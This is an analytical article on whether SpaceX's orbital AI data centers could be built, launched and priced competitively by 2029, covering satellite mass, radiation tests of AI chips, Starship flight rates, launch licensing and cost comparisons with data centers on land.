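Gaalema and colleagues at the University of Austin published a design in April 2026 that would, in theory, weigh less than 10 kilograms per kilowatt. Conventional designs keep the solar panels, the computer and the radiator apart, and each needs its own supporting structure. The Austin design combines them in panels 1.7 meters square and less than a centimeter thick, each of which powers one kilowatt of computing.

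Sunlight falls on thin solar cells at the front. A narrow gap behind the cells limits the heat that leaks backward. The chips sit in this gap, attached to a vapor chamber, a sealed, flat container that holds a little water at low pressure. The water boils at the chips, spreads through the chamber as vapor and condenses on the cooler parts of the rear wall, which serves as the radiator. A mesh draws the liquid back to the chips, so the panel needs no pump. The chamber also supports the solar cells, so the cells can be very light.

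This design uses the rear of the panel as the radiator instead of a hot, compact one. The rear has the same area as the solar cells in front, so it can stay at about 35 °C. The chips would run at about 41 °C, where Gaalema and colleagues expect them to be faster and use less energy. The radiator makes up most of the panel's weight, but the whole panel weighs only about 3.1 kilograms per square meter.

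A full satellite would have 16,000 panels and 16 megawatts of computing. It would weigh about 150 tons and unroll to be 2.2 kilometers long. The estimate is 112 kilowatts per ton, or just under 9 kilograms per kilowatt. If debris punctured one vapor chamber, the satellite would lose one of its 16,000 panels.

Nobody has built any of this, and the calculation assumes that engineers develop custom versions of every component, including the chips, the vapor chambers and a new type of solar cell. The chips, wiring, heat spreader and shielding in each one-kilowatt panel would weigh less than 700 grams, and SpaceX couldn't use Nvidia's rack-sized computer. At 150 tons, the satellite would be too heavy for the current Starship, which is supposed to carry 100 tons. The design gives good reason to think that 10 kilograms per kilowatt is physically possible, but little reason to expect it by 2029.

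### Radiation damage and Google's beam test

Fast protons and heavier particles from the Sun and deep space damage chips in two ways. Total ionizing dose is slow damage from electric charge that builds up in the chip's insulating layers over months and years until transistors stop working properly. Single-event effects are immediate and occur when one particle leaves a track of charge that flips a bit from 0 to 1 or crashes the machine. Shielding reduces the slow damage considerably, but it can't stop the most energetic particles.

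Van Berkel rules out radiation-hardened chips for affordable AI in orbit, because they cost more, run slower and lag several generations behind ordinary chips. SpaceX nevertheless plans to use radiation-hardened chips from Terafab in later satellites, according to TechSpot. Those chips would be worth launching only if they avoided the usual loss of speed.

Google's engineers tested whether ordinary AI chips could survive radiation in orbit. They used a cyclotron at the University of California, Davis, to fire protons at a Trillium TPU, one of the company's AI processors, and its host server. The hardware was running software that included memory tests, heavy calculation and a working language-model program. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect a dose of about 150 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation) a year in a sun-synchronous orbit behind shielding equivalent to 10 millimeters of aluminum,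 or 750 rad over five years.

The memory was the first part to malfunction, after 2,000 rad, nearly three times the five-year dose. Everything else kept working up to 15,000 rad, the highest dose the team tested on a single chip. This is strong evidence that gradual radiation damage won't rule out ordinary chips, provided they have enough shielding.

Radiation shielding adds weight. Turyshev puts the five-year dose behind only a few millimeters of aluminum at about 5,000 rad, well above the level at which the memory in Google's chips became unreliable. A box the size of a server rack has about 9 square meters of surface, so 10 millimeters of aluminum around it would weigh roughly 250 kilograms. That would add about 2 kilograms per kilowatt to AI1, a fifth of Musk's target. Engineers could reduce this by shielding only the chips and placing other equipment around them.

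Sudden errors are the less settled problem. The chip produced a silent error, a wrong result with no warning, about once every 17 rad of radiation. In orbit, that would be roughly nine a year for each chip, or one in about three million requests if the chip answered one per second. Most chatbot users would never notice. The memory also had errors that it detected but couldn't repair, about once every 44 rad, or three or four a year in orbit.

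Errors are more frequent across a large group of chips working on one job. If Nvidia's processors were as sensitive as Google's, an AI1 satellite with 72 of them would have between one and two silent errors a day. A gigawatt of such satellites would have one about every six seconds. Someone asking a question is affected only by errors in the few chips that answer it, but an error during training can spread into the model and affect all later calculations. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues leave the effect on training and the effectiveness of countermeasures for further study.

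The test also used only protons, but cosmic rays include heavier nuclei that deposit much more charge in one strike. The beam delivered up to 1,000 rad a minute, which is several years' dose in space, so the test couldn't show how slow radiation damage combines with years of heat and wear. The results for one Google chip may not apply to Nvidia's chips, which have a different design. Running a few AI1 satellites for a year would resolve more of these uncertainties than another week of cyclotron testing.

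### The measurement that would settle the dispute over mass

The same satellites could settle the argument about weight. SpaceX would need to divide a satellite's full launch mass, including propellant, by the power its chips draw continuously. That power must be averaged over many complete orbits, with the radiator at a steady temperature and the chips running at their normal speed. A brief peak would prove little, because a battery can supply the electricity and the coolant can absorb the heat for a few minutes. SpaceX should repeat the measurement after a year, when radiation has weakened the solar panels and some chips may have failed.

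Under Musk's target, a satellite that sustains 120 kilowatts could weigh at most 1.2 tons. SpaceX's figure for AI1 implies 1.7 to 2.1 tons, and Turyshev's range implies 4.1 to 7.1. Even a rough measurement of mass would distinguish between these figures. If SpaceX kept the mass secret, outsiders could still set an upper limit by counting the satellites in each launch. For example, if a Starship that can lift 100 tons releases 50 satellites, they can't average more than two tons each. Outsiders would still need SpaceX, or a customer using the chips, to disclose the sustained power.

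## Whether Starship can fly often enough by 2029

The weight of the satellites determines how many times Starship has to fly:

Flights = gigawatts × 1,000 × (kg/kW) ÷ payload in tons

At SpaceX's target of 10 kilograms per kilowatt, a gigawatt of computing weighs 10,000 tons and needs 100 flights carrying 100 tons each. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, which is within Turyshev's range, it needs 400 flights. The last column of the table shows how many flights it would take to add 50 gigawatts in orbit in a year, the amount SemiAnalysis expects the world to add on land in 2027.

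| Mass per kilowatt | Payload | Flights for 1 GW | Flights for 50 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg | 100 tons | 100 | 5,000 |
| 10 kg | 200 tons | 50 | 2,500 |
| 20 kg | 100 tons | 200 | 10,000 |
| 20 kg | 200 tons | 100 | 5,000 |
| 40 kg | 100 tons | 400 | 20,000 |
| 40 kg | 200 tons | 200 | 10,000 |

The first AI satellites will probably weigh 15 to 30 kilograms per kilowatt, so the third row is the most realistic for the current rocket. Its 10,000 flights a year is also Musk's target, but for 2030, according to Wall (2026) in *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?* That is more than one launch an hour, and about 60 times the number of Falcon 9 missions SpaceX flew in 2025. SpaceX flew 165 that year, about half of all orbital launches worldwide, according to PitchBook's *SpaceX Initiation Report* (2026).

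Musk's forecasts are at least consistent with each other. In September he wrote that Starship was "2 to 3 years away from hourly flights" (Boyle, 2026, *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight*). Hourly flights could carry about 88 gigawatts of computing a year at 10 kilograms per kilowatt. If the rocket and the satellites both met their targets, computing in orbit could overtake computing on land in about 2029.

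A much lower goal of 10 gigawatts a year, about what Musk expects SpaceX alone to add on land in 2027, would take 1,000 flights a year at the target weight and 2,000 at twice that weight. Starship has flown four times so far this year.

### What Starship has done so far

Starship has two stages. The Super Heavy booster lifts the rocket off the pad and turns back within minutes. The upper stage, which SpaceX calls Ship, carries the satellites to orbit. SpaceX wants to catch both with mechanical arms on the launch tower and fly them again.

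The current version, V3, first flew in the spring of 2026. On its second flight, on July 24, the ship deployed some of SpaceX's new V3 Starlink satellites and splashed down intact, according to *Lucky 13! Starship Deploys Starlink Satellites and Splashes Down Intact* (Boyle, 2026). The ship had not reached orbit, so the satellites burned up after a few tests.

Starship reached orbit for the first time on September 28. One of the booster's 33 engines and one of the ship's six shut down early. SpaceX's team debated for a few minutes whether to continue, then fired the ship's engines for another 19 seconds to complete the climb. The ship released 26 working V3 satellites at an altitude of 270 kilometers. Because of the engine trouble, SpaceX cut the mission from ten hours to a little over three and brought the ship down in the Pacific, Boyle reported.

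The next flight, on November 13, produced the most important result so far. The ship returned to Texas after 14 orbits and about 22 hours, and the tower caught it on SpaceX's first attempt to catch a ship. The ship had released another 26 Starlink satellites, according to Inquisitr's *SpaceX catches Starship from space for the first time* (2026). SpaceX had meant to catch the booster too, but diverted it to the Gulf of Mexico after a low-fuel alarm. Inquisitr reported that the booster exploded over the Gulf, but Boyle (2026), in *SpaceX Launches Starship But Passes Up Booster Catch for Safety's Sake*, describes a deliberate diversion and a "fiery plunge", so any explosion probably came at the very end.

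SpaceX has caught three boosters, all of them models older than V3, and has flown two boosters a second time. It has not yet flown any ship twice. Next Spaceflight, a site that tracks individual rockets, lists only one flight for Ship 42, the ship the tower caught.

SpaceX has also not shown that V3 can carry its planned 100 tons. Gene (2026) notes in *Elon Musk is already planning a bigger Starship* that the 200-ton version could be the next one, V4. Reports usually put a V3 Starlink at around two tons, so the 26 on the test flight would have been about half a full load. SpaceX may have left a margin on purpose because it was a test. But according to SpaceX's transcript of the August call, finance chief Bret Johnsen said that Starship aims to quadruple Falcon 9's payload. A reusable Falcon 9 carries about 17 tons, so his statement, taken literally, implies a Starship payload of about 70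 tons. At 70 tons, every flight count based on a 100-ton payload would rise by more than 40%.

### Why the upper stage sets the pace

If SpaceX lost the ship on every flight, it could fly only as often as it could build new ones. Falcon 9 has this limit because its booster returns but its upper stage doesn't. SpaceX had to build about 165 upper stages for its 2025 flights, about one every two days. Without ship reuse, 5,000 Starship flights a year would require almost 14 new ships a day, each with six large engines (nine in V4) and a heat shield.

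With reuse, the number of ships SpaceX needs is the number of flights per day multiplied by the days each ship takes to fly again. For 5,000 flights a year, the fleet would have to be this large:

| Time between flights of one ship | Ships needed |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 14 |
| 1 week | 96 |
| 1 month | about 410 |
| 221 days | about 3,000 |

The last row uses SpaceX's record with Booster 15, which flew on March 6, 2025 and again on October 13, according to Space Launch Now's *Starship*. Booster 14 flew again after a little over four months. These gaps show how much has to change, but they are a poor guide to how fast a finished Starship could fly again, because SpaceX was testing rather than hurrying in both cases.

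The ship is harder to reuse than the booster because it comes back from orbital speed and has to shed more than twenty times as much energy per kilogram. It also has to wait in orbit until the Earth's rotation brings the launch site back underneath, which typically happens once or twice a day. Even a perfectly reusable ship would therefore be hard to fly much more than once a day, whereas one booster could in principle launch several ships a day.

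Musk told analysts in August that he considered the heat shield problem solved and saw no remaining technical obstacle to rapid reuse. He had decent evidence, since the ship from the July flight was still floating in the ocean and its heat shield looked in good condition. But a heat shield that survives one flight may still need weeks of inspection and repair before the next. NASA never launched the same Space Shuttle orbiter twice in less than 54 days, though its engineers had expected to do far better. The Next Web's *Starship came home in one piece* suggests that a ship caught at the launch site could fly again in days, and Gene reports that Ship 42 could fly again within weeks. The best single piece of evidence about Starship's future flight rate is probably the condition of Ship 42's tiles, which only SpaceX knows.

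### Launch sites and licenses

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses US rocket launches, allows SpaceX 25 Starship launches a year from Starbase, its site in South Texas. SpaceX has asked for more, and the FAA's *Notice of Intent to Prepare a Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement* (2026), published in October, describes a first phase of up to 100 launches a year and a second of up to 456, on weekdays only. The second phase would begin "within several years".

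The FAA is still deciding what to study in its review of SpaceX's Starship plan for Starbase. It is accepting comments until December 7 and has not yet published a draft, according to Jspace News' *FAA extends Starbase comments on SpaceX Starship plan* (2026). Musk expects Starship to fly at least once a day by about August 2027. For Starbase alone to support that rate, the FAA would have to finish the review and approve most of the second phase by summer 2027.

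SpaceX is also preparing two sites in Florida, Launch Complex 39A and Space Launch Complex 37. The FAA completed its environmental review of 39A in February and announced a further review of 37 in September. The original reviews covered up to 44 launches a year at 39A and 76 at 37. If SpaceX got everything it has asked for in Texas and Florida, it could fly 576 times a year. That would put 5.8 gigawatts of computing into orbit at the target weight and 2.9 gigawatts at twice the weight, still less than SpaceX plans to add on land in 2027. SpaceX is also working on a site in Louisiana, but 5,000 flights a year would take about eleven sites as busy as Starbase in its second phase.

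Starbase's flight paths also don't suit AI satellites. Under the FAA proposal, rockets would leave on headings between 40 and 115 degrees from north. Without a turn in flight that uses a lot of fuel, those headings lead to orbits tilted at most about 55 degrees to the equator. The sun-synchronous orbit that SpaceX wants for its AI satellites has a tilt of about 98 degrees, so a rocket has to head almost due north or south. It also carries less, because it gets no boost from the Earth's rotation. SpaceX would need to launch most of its AI satellites from somewhere else, persuade the FAA to allow new flight paths over land, or accept orbits with more time in shadow.

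Launch licenses may become much easier to get. In July the FAA proposed to ease environmental reviews of commercial launches (Pawlyk, 2026, *FAA seeks to ease environmental reviews for commercial space launches*). The Trump administration sees these reviews as red tape in a new space race. The proposal would let the agency waive requirements from 13 federal laws, including the Clean Air Act and the Endangered Species Act. Johnson (2026), in *The Launch Rate Is Going Up. Our Oversight Should Too*, opposes it and points out that the FAA's projections range from 500 to 10,000 launches a year. Still, Starship hasn't come near the present limit of 25 flights a year, so licenses aren't holding it back today.

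Accidents could become a bigger obstacle than paperwork. Even if Starship failed only once in 500 flights, 5,000 flights a year would mean ten failures a year. The FAA normally grounds a rocket after a serious failure, often for weeks. SpaceX would have to persuade the agency to treat a lost Starship more like a lost cargo plane, which usually doesn't ground every plane of the same model.

### Propellant, satellites and chips

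Supplying propellant is mostly a problem at the launch site. A V3 Starship burns very roughly 5,000 tons per flight, a bit over a fifth of it methane and the rest liquid oxygen. Five thousand flights a year would use about 5.5 million tons of methane, less than 1% of US natural gas production. Making the oxygen would take roughly a gigawatt of electricity, which is small compared with the 50 gigawatts of satellites those flights could carry. But each flight needs about 250 truckloads of propellant, so a site with several launches a day needs its own gas pipeline and oxygen plants, along with the permits and power to run them. Getting those would bring the same delays that Musk wants to avoid by moving computing to space.

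SpaceX would also have to build the satellites. Ten gigawatts a year would require about 57,000 of the upgraded AI1 satellites, or 157 a day. In 2025 SpaceX launched roughly 3,000 Starlinks, about eight a day. An AI1 is much bigger than a Starlink and carries a rack of expensive chips.

At the original AI1's ratio of panel area to computing power, those 10 gigawatts need 50 square kilometers of solar panels. The panels' modest 18% efficiency suggests they use ordinary silicon cells, which factories, mostly in China, already make by the hundreds of gigawatts a year. If so, the cells shouldn't be scarce. The harder job is turning them into very light panels that fold up for launch and survive for years in orbit.

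Chips for orbit would come out of the same supply that SpaceX uses on land. Musk told analysts that the company expects to receive "a very significant percent" of Nvidia's graphics processors next year. New computing capacity on land was paying for itself in less than a year, so SpaceX would give up a lot of money by holding chips back for a rocket that might be late.

AI satellites also have to share Starship with other cargo. SpaceX wants 100,000 V3 Starlinks, according to Wall, and NASA is counting on Starship for its Moon landings. Musk said in August that SpaceX needed about 1,000 V3 satellites in orbit to improve Starlink's service, and expected to have them by about the second quarter of 2027. Meeting that target by the end of June 2027 would take roughly 36 more flights with 26 satellites on each, or 16 with 60 on each. Starlink already earns money, so SpaceX has a strong reason to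 give it the first few dozen flights.

### Musk's earlier dates for Starship

Musk has forecast Starship's progress for years, usually with a date. Several of his 2026 forecasts concern the tower catch. In July he planned to try it on the next flight unless the data revealed a problem, The Next Web reported. By August he had changed that to "in a few months", according to Starlust's *No Starship catch using tower on flight 14*. In October he expected to try to catch both stages in November and thought success "more likely than not" (Wall, 2026, *SpaceX will attempt 1st-ever double Starship rocket catch on next test launch*).

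| Date and occasion | What Musk forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| September 28, 2019, talk in Boca Chica | Starship reaches orbit in less than six months | It reached orbit on September 28, 2026 |
| November 2021, talk to the US National Academies | About a dozen flights in 2022 | None; the first full rocket flew in April 2023 |
| May 2025, post after the ninth flight | The next three flights come three to four weeks apart | Gaps of 13 weeks, 7 weeks and more than six months |
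| July 2026, post | SpaceX tries to catch the ship on the 14th flight | It caught the ship on the 15th, in November |
| August 4, 2026, earnings call | The 14th flight takes place at the end of August | September 28 |
| August 2026, post | SpaceX catches the ship "in a few months" | It did, about three months later |
| October 2026 | SpaceX more likely than not catches both stages in November | It caught the ship but not the booster |

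The first row is the worst miss, since Starship reached orbit seven years to the day after the talk. It is also the least fair, because in 2019 SpaceX had only a prototype and later redesigned the rocket several times. The forecast from May 2025 is more relevant. It concerned the pace of flights, SpaceX had already flown nine times, and every gap still turned out nearly twice as long as Musk had said, or longer. (A ship blew up on a test stand that June, which explains much of the first delay. Any plan for hourly flights has to allow for such things.)

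His forecasts have become better this year. The delays are now weeks or months, and SpaceX caught a ship from orbit in 2026, as he had hoped in August. This is a small selection, and misses are easier to remember than hits. But his recent successes were all forecasts of single events a few months away, and he has a poor record of forecasting sustained flight rates three years ahead.

The wait for the 14th flight was twice as long as Musk had predicted on August 4. If hourly flights also took twice as long as he expects, they would begin between late 2030 and late 2032. The delay may not be twofold, but most of his past forecasts of flight rates missed by more than that.

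### The Falcon 9 counterexample

People have doubted SpaceX's plans before and been badly wrong. Many in the industry thought reusing boosters would never pay. SpaceX landed its first Falcon 9 booster in December 2015 and reflew one in March 2017. PitchBook estimated this March that the company had reflown boosters 529 times. Anyone who dismissed everything Musk said about Falcon 9 and Starlink would have missed the biggest change in spaceflight in decades.

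How fast this happened matters more for 2029. These are SpaceX's Falcon launches per year, counting the larger Falcon Heavy:

| Year | Launches |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 18 |
| 2018 | 21 |
| 2019 | 13 |
| 2020 | 26 |
| 2021 | 31 |
| 2022 | 61 |
| 2023 | 96 |
| 2024 | 134 |
| 2025 | 165 |

Yearly launches less than doubled in the three years after the first reflight, then grew more than sixfold in the next five, or about 45% a year on average. SpaceX reported 78 launches in the first half of 2026, so growth may have stopped for now.

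Starship's flight rate could well grow faster than Falcon 9's did. In 2017 SpaceX had no satellite network of its own to launch, and now it plans tens of thousands of new Starlinks. It also has far more money now, and its engineers have learned a lot about reuse. If SpaceX can catch Starship's upper stage and refuel it like an aircraft, it won't need a new one for every flight, which it does with Falcon 9.

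But to go from four flights in 2026 to 5,000 in 2029, Starship would have to increase its flights almost elevenfold each year for three years. Even reaching 1,000 would take more than sixfold growth each year. Falcon's flights roughly doubled in its best year in the table.

Given this record, someone who started out giving Musk's flight rates an even chance should probably lower that to about one in twenty for 1,000 Starship flights in 2029, and to well under one in a hundred for 5,000. These odds are a judgment, and a few quick reflights of Ship 42 would be a good reason to raise the estimate for 1,000 flights. The odds also cover only the rocket. Thousands of flights would do little for Musk's forecast if the satellites were late or most flights carried something else.

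### Flight rates that would keep 2029 alive

The table below assumes that the number of Starship flights grows by the same factor each year, starting from the four so far in 2026. It also assumes a 100-ton payload and, generously, that every flight in 2029 carries AI satellites.

| Added in orbit in 2029 | Flights in 2027 | Flights in 2028 | Flights in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GW at 10 kg/kW | 25 | 160 | 1,000 |
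| 10 GW at 20 kg/kW | 32 | 250 | 2,000 |
| 50 GW at 10 kg/kW | 43 | 460 | 5,000 |
| 50 GW at 20 kg/kW | 54 | 740 | 10,000 |

A V4 that carries 200 tons would halve the flights needed in 2029. Musk has said that V4 will fly in 2027, but a new version can reduce the flight rate at first. More than six months passed between the last V2 flight and the first V3 flight.

If Starship flies fewer than about 25 times in 2027 and 150 times in 2028, even 10 gigawatts in 2029 will be practically out of reach. If it is flying every day by August 2027, as Musk expects, it will make about 150 flights in the rest of that year, and its flight rate will no longer be the best reason to doubt his date.

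If Starship does very well but falls short of Musk's hopes, it might fly 25 times in 2027, 100 times in 2028 and 300 times in 2029. Falcon's flight rate has never grown that fast over three years. If satellites weigh 20 kilograms per kilowatt, those 300 flights could add at most 1.5 gigawatts of computing in 2029, about 3% of what SemiAnalysis expects the world to add on land in 2027.

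## Whether computing in orbit would cost less than on the ground

Even if Starship flies often, customers will compare the price of computing in orbit with the price on land. Musk forecast in January and February that orbit would become the cheapest place for AI computing by early 2029. The satellites would have to be very cheap for that to happen, because electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing, as Masayoshi Son said.

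### What a gigawatt costs on land

A one-gigawatt AI data center costs $35 billion to $60 billion to build and about $0.9 billion a year to run, according to van Berkel.

| Item | Cost for 1 GW |
|---|---|
| Chips and servers | $12–20 billion |
| Electrical equipment | $14–18 billion |
| Cooling | $5–10 billion |
| Land and construction | $7–12 billion |
| Networking | $1–2 billion |
| Water and utilities | $0.5–1 billion |
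| Electricity, each year | $0.6 billion |
| Labor, maintenance and taxes, each year | $0.25–0.4 billion |

The building items add up to slightly more than the stated total. The electricity bill works out to about 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, a normal price for American industry.

In van Berkel's estimate, chips and servers are 35 to 40% of the building cost. A May headline in *The finances of AI*, by the AI research group Epoch AI, puts servers at 60% of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt site. Most of the difference comes from servers' shorter lifespan. If servers last five years and everything else lasts fifteen, servers are about half of the yearly cost in van Berkel's figures. Van Berkel's hardware prices also look low. They imply $1.5 million to $2.5 million per rack, while press reports usually put Nvidia's recent racks at $3 million or more.

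Epoch AI's split is the better guide to the yearly cost of computing, though the two sources aren't fully independent, because van Berkel drew partly on Epoch's data. In its model, Epoch puts the total at $8.5 million a year per megawatt, or $8.5 billion per gigawatt, of which servers would be about $5.1 billion. Van Berkel's $0.6 billion for electricity would be 7% of Epoch's total, which matches Son's figure.

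### The same chips on both sides

SpaceX will pay for chips whether it puts them in orbit or on the ground. *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the computer due to fly in 2027. It fits 72 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin graphics processors and 36 ordinary processors into a third of the space they normally take up. Musk wants to install the same machine on the ground, so a cheaper or better version would help computing in orbit and on the ground equally.

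Moving to orbit would save the cost of a building, a substation and chillers, as well as the electricity bill. Together with running costs, these make up the other 40% of Epoch's total, or $3.4 billion a year for a gigawatt. That is the most that moving to orbit could save, before subtracting the cost of buying and launching the satellites. If the satellites cost twice as much as the facilities they replace, computing would cost 40% more than on the ground.

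### The break-even condition

Turyshev turns this comparison into a formula. For each kilowatt of computing, the satellite without its chips must cost no more than the facilities on land without theirs:

(L + B) × m + C_link + C_ops ≤ C_land

L is the price of launching a kilogram, and B is the cost of building and testing a kilogram of satellite. Their sum times m, the mass per kilowatt, is the cost of putting one kilowatt in orbit. C_link is the cost of communicating with the ground, and C_ops covers operations, insurance and disposal. C_land is the cost of the building, cooling and electrical equipment on land. Turyshev puts it at $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt, depending on the region and on how much backup equipment and grid work the site needs.

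Leaving out communication and operations for now, dividing C_land by the mass gives the most that a company can spend on each kilogram:

- At 40 kg/kW, within Turyshev's own range, launch and construction together can cost $250 to $1,000 per kilogram.
- At 10 kg/kW, SpaceX's target, they can cost $1,000 to $4,000.

Cutting weight to a quarter would save as much as cutting the price of everything launched to a quarter. Doing both is hard because the lightest solar panels and radiators tend to cost the most per kilogram.

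Every $1,000 per kilowatt spent on communication or operations lowers the allowance by $25 per kilogram if the system weighs 40 kilograms per kilowatt, and by $100 per kilogram if it weighs 10. In one of Turyshev's examples, an operator's own network of ground stations costs $10,000 per kilowatt, as much as an entire cheap facility on land. SpaceX should spend far less because it already has Starlink, but it would be using capacity that it could otherwise sell to internet customers.

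### The price of a kilogram in orbit

SpaceX lists a Falcon 9 launch at $74 million for up to 22 tons, which Turyshev converts to about $3,360 per kilogram. That is 3.4 to 13.5 times the allowance at 40 kg/kW, which must also cover the satellite. The $3,360 figure is also on the low side, because a Falcon 9 whose booster returns carries only about 17 tons, which raises the price to about $4,350 per kilogram. At 10 kg/kW, and compared with the most expensive facilities on land, $3,360 would fall within the allowance and leave $640 per kilogram to build the satellite. Forethought uses a lower figure for today, about $1,500 per kilogram, close to the list price of the larger Falcon Heavy.

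Most of the calculations that favor orbit assume that Starship will cut the price of launch to $200 per kilogram. Van Berkel calculates that launching a gigawatt of capacity would then cost $2 billion if the equipment weighed 10 kg per kilowatt, a modest sum beside a $35 billion data center. At 40 kg per kilowatt, the launch would cost $8 billion.

Google's date of about 2035 for the $200 launch price comes from extending a trend. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that SpaceX's lowest price per kilogram has fallen by about 20% each time the total mass it has launched has doubled. To continue that trend to $200, SpaceX would need about 180 Starship launches a year. With 70% fewer launches, the price would still reach $300 by the same date. But the price has fallen mostly in jumps, when Falcon 9 and then Falcon Heavy entered service, so a smooth curve is a doubtful guide to when the next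 one will come.

The same paper's second estimate is much more favorable to Musk's forecast. From Starship's published specifications, Google's team calculated that a launch could cost SpaceX about $60 per kilogram if each part of the rocket flew ten times, and $15 if each flew a hundred times. Even with a 75% profit margin, ten flights per part would mean a price below $250. The price depends more on reuse than on the date, so if SpaceX reflies its ships routinely in 2028, $200 could come years before 2035.

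If launches were cheap, building a satellite would cost more than launching it. SpaceX doesn't publish what a Starlink satellite costs to build, but outside estimates are very roughly $1,000 per kilogram. At that rate, a satellite weighing 40 kg/kW would cost as much as the most expensive facility on land, even if the launch were free. AI1, at SpaceX's own figure of 14 to 18 kg/kW, would cost about $17,000 to $22,000 per kilowatt, including launch at $200 per kilogram. This is within Turyshev's range for facilities on land, so on this first test AI1 looks competitive with an expensive site but costs much more than a cheap one.

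### Satellites that nobody repairs

The first test compares purchase prices, but a satellite doesn't last as long as a building. In the merger memo, as van Berkel quotes it, Musk promised computing in orbit with "no ongoing operational or maintenance needs". That is true only in that no one will go up to make repairs. Satellites typically work for five to seven years before their operators bring them down, and robotic repair is more than ten years from maturity, according to BCG. Lux Research's *Are Orbital Data Centers the Future of AI Infrastructure?* adds that the same solar and cooling equipment would last far longer on Earth.

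Some satellites will also fail early. If an operator loses them at a steady rate λ over a planned life of T years, each unit of computing that it actually delivers costs more by this factor:

Penalty = λT ÷ (1 − e^(−λT))

With a 10% yearly loss rate and a five-year life, the average satellite delivers about 3.9 years of computing instead of five, which raises the cost per unit of computing by 27%. Turyshev also accounts for obsolescence. If new chips make the old ones lose 20% of their value each year, the combined loss rate is 30% and the total increase in cost per unit is 93%.

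Aging chips leave orbit about 22% worse off than land, not 93%, because chips on land become obsolete just as fast and carry a 58% penalty by the same formula (1.93 ÷ 1.58 ≈ 1.22). Satellites have two further problems. Their chips earn nothing during assembly, testing and launch, and at 20% a year they lose nearly a tenth of their value in a six-month wait. An operator on land can also replace old chips and keep the building, whereas a satellite's panels and radiators burn up with its computer.

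Turyshev applies the 27% to the satellite and treats the chips as costing the same in orbit as on the ground. But when debris or a failed thruster destroys a satellite, its working chips are lost too. On Epoch's figures, 27% of the yearly server cost is about $1.4 billion for a gigawatt, more than twice the electricity bill that orbit avoids.

A loss rate of 10% may be too pessimistic for SpaceX, given its experience with Starlink. In a later paper, Turyshev sets a target of 1 to 3% a year for the complete loss of a 100-kilowatt satellite. The table shows how the loss rate affects the most that launch and construction together could cost per kilogram. The first row uses the simple condition. The others compare yearly costs at 7% interest, assuming a satellite lasts five years and a building fifteen, and credit orbit with the $0.6 billion electricity saving. The last two rows also count the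 chips lost with the satellites.

| What the comparison includes | At 40 kg/kW | At 10 kg/kW |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price only | $250–1,000 | $1,000–4,000 |
| Yearly cost, no early losses | $175–510 | $700–2,050 |
| Yearly cost, 2% of satellites lost a year | $140–460 | $560–1,850 |
| Yearly cost, 10% of satellites lost a year | $25–290 | $100–1,170 |

If satellites cost $1,000 per kilogram to build, computing in orbit is not cheaper than on the ground in any of the 40 kg/kW cases once yearly costs are included. At 10 kg/kW, it can still cost less than computing at expensive sites on land if SpaceX loses few satellites.

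Repairing the satellites could spread their cost over more years, but it would take frequent servicing and extra mass. Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, estimates that each megawatt would need about 400 robotic operations a year, most of them planned upgrades rather than repairs, and about 6.6 tons of cargo. A gigawatt would need over a thousand operations a day. The satellites would also have to be heavier, at 50 to 75 kg/kW, to make room for replaceable parts, spares and robots. The title of Tomaswick's (2026) article on the paper, *Robots, Not Astronauts, Will Have to Fix Space Data Centers*, fits the first generation, but Turyshev's cost cases allow for dedicated human crews at several hundred megawatts and above.

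The amount of cargo needed to service satellites in orbit supports SpaceX's decision to throw them away instead. Servicing takes 6.6 tons of cargo per megawatt each year. At $200 per kilogram, launching it costs $1.3 million, about twice the price of a year's electricity on land. If a satellite weighs 40 kg per kilowatt, replacing all of it every five years takes 8 tons per megawatt a year, so servicing saves little. If it weighs 10 kg per kilowatt, replacement takes only 2 tons.

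### What the published comparisons find

Forethought and Google both compare the cost of power in orbit with its cost on land, and both reach encouraging results for orbit. Forethought finds that solar power in orbit would cost the same as off-grid power on land at a launch price of about $250 per kilogram, and would be cheaper than every current source on land at about $50. Google's team calculates that at $200 per kilogram, launching a satellite like the second-generation Starlink would cost about $810 a year for each kilowatt of solar power, spread over the satellite's life. Electricity at American data centers costs $570 to $3,000 a year per kilowatt.

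Google's comparison includes the cost of launching the satellite but not of building it, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say it isn't a full economic analysis. If the same satellite cost $1,000 per kilogram to build, that would add about $4,000 a year per kilowatt. Some of that would replace spending on buildings and cooling, but it is far too large to leave out. Forethought's $250 is more useful because it is the price at which computing in orbit can compete with a company that has given up on getting power from the grid. However, it covers only energy, which is the smaller part of the total cost.

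On November 29, *Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?* (Tomaswick, 2026) summarized Turyshev's final paper, which combines the earlier analyses. Turyshev estimates that even if launches cost $100 per kilogram, orbital data centers would cost 19 to 29% more than those on land at current electricity prices. The costs would be equal only if electricity on land cost about 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is more than three times what industry pays in Texas and more than the 21 cents it pays in California.

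These numbers fit Epoch's. A 19% premium on $8.5 billion a year is $1.6 billion, which is how much a gigawatt site's annual electricity bill would rise if the price went from 7 to about 25 cents per kilowatt-hour. A 29% premium would be equivalent to a price of about 35 cents. Weight explains much of the premium. Turyshev's one-gigawatt system needs 12,000 tons of new hardware a year, which would cost $1.2 billion to launch even at $100 per kilogram. With satellites at SpaceX's target weight, that would fall to about 2,000 tons a year if they lasted five years. This would save $1 billion a year and cut the premium to between 7 and 17%. Lighter satellites might also be cheaper to build.

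In the final paper, Turyshev also tests an idea that David T raised in the comments on Forethought's study: leaving the radiators and frames in orbit and replacing only the computers. He finds that this cuts the cargo by 43% but the cost of each completed calculation by only 10%, because the new processors and memory are the largest expense. If only the processors are replaced, the old memory and networking limit their performance, so the system does 17% less work than one with entirely new computers, and its computing costs 15% more.

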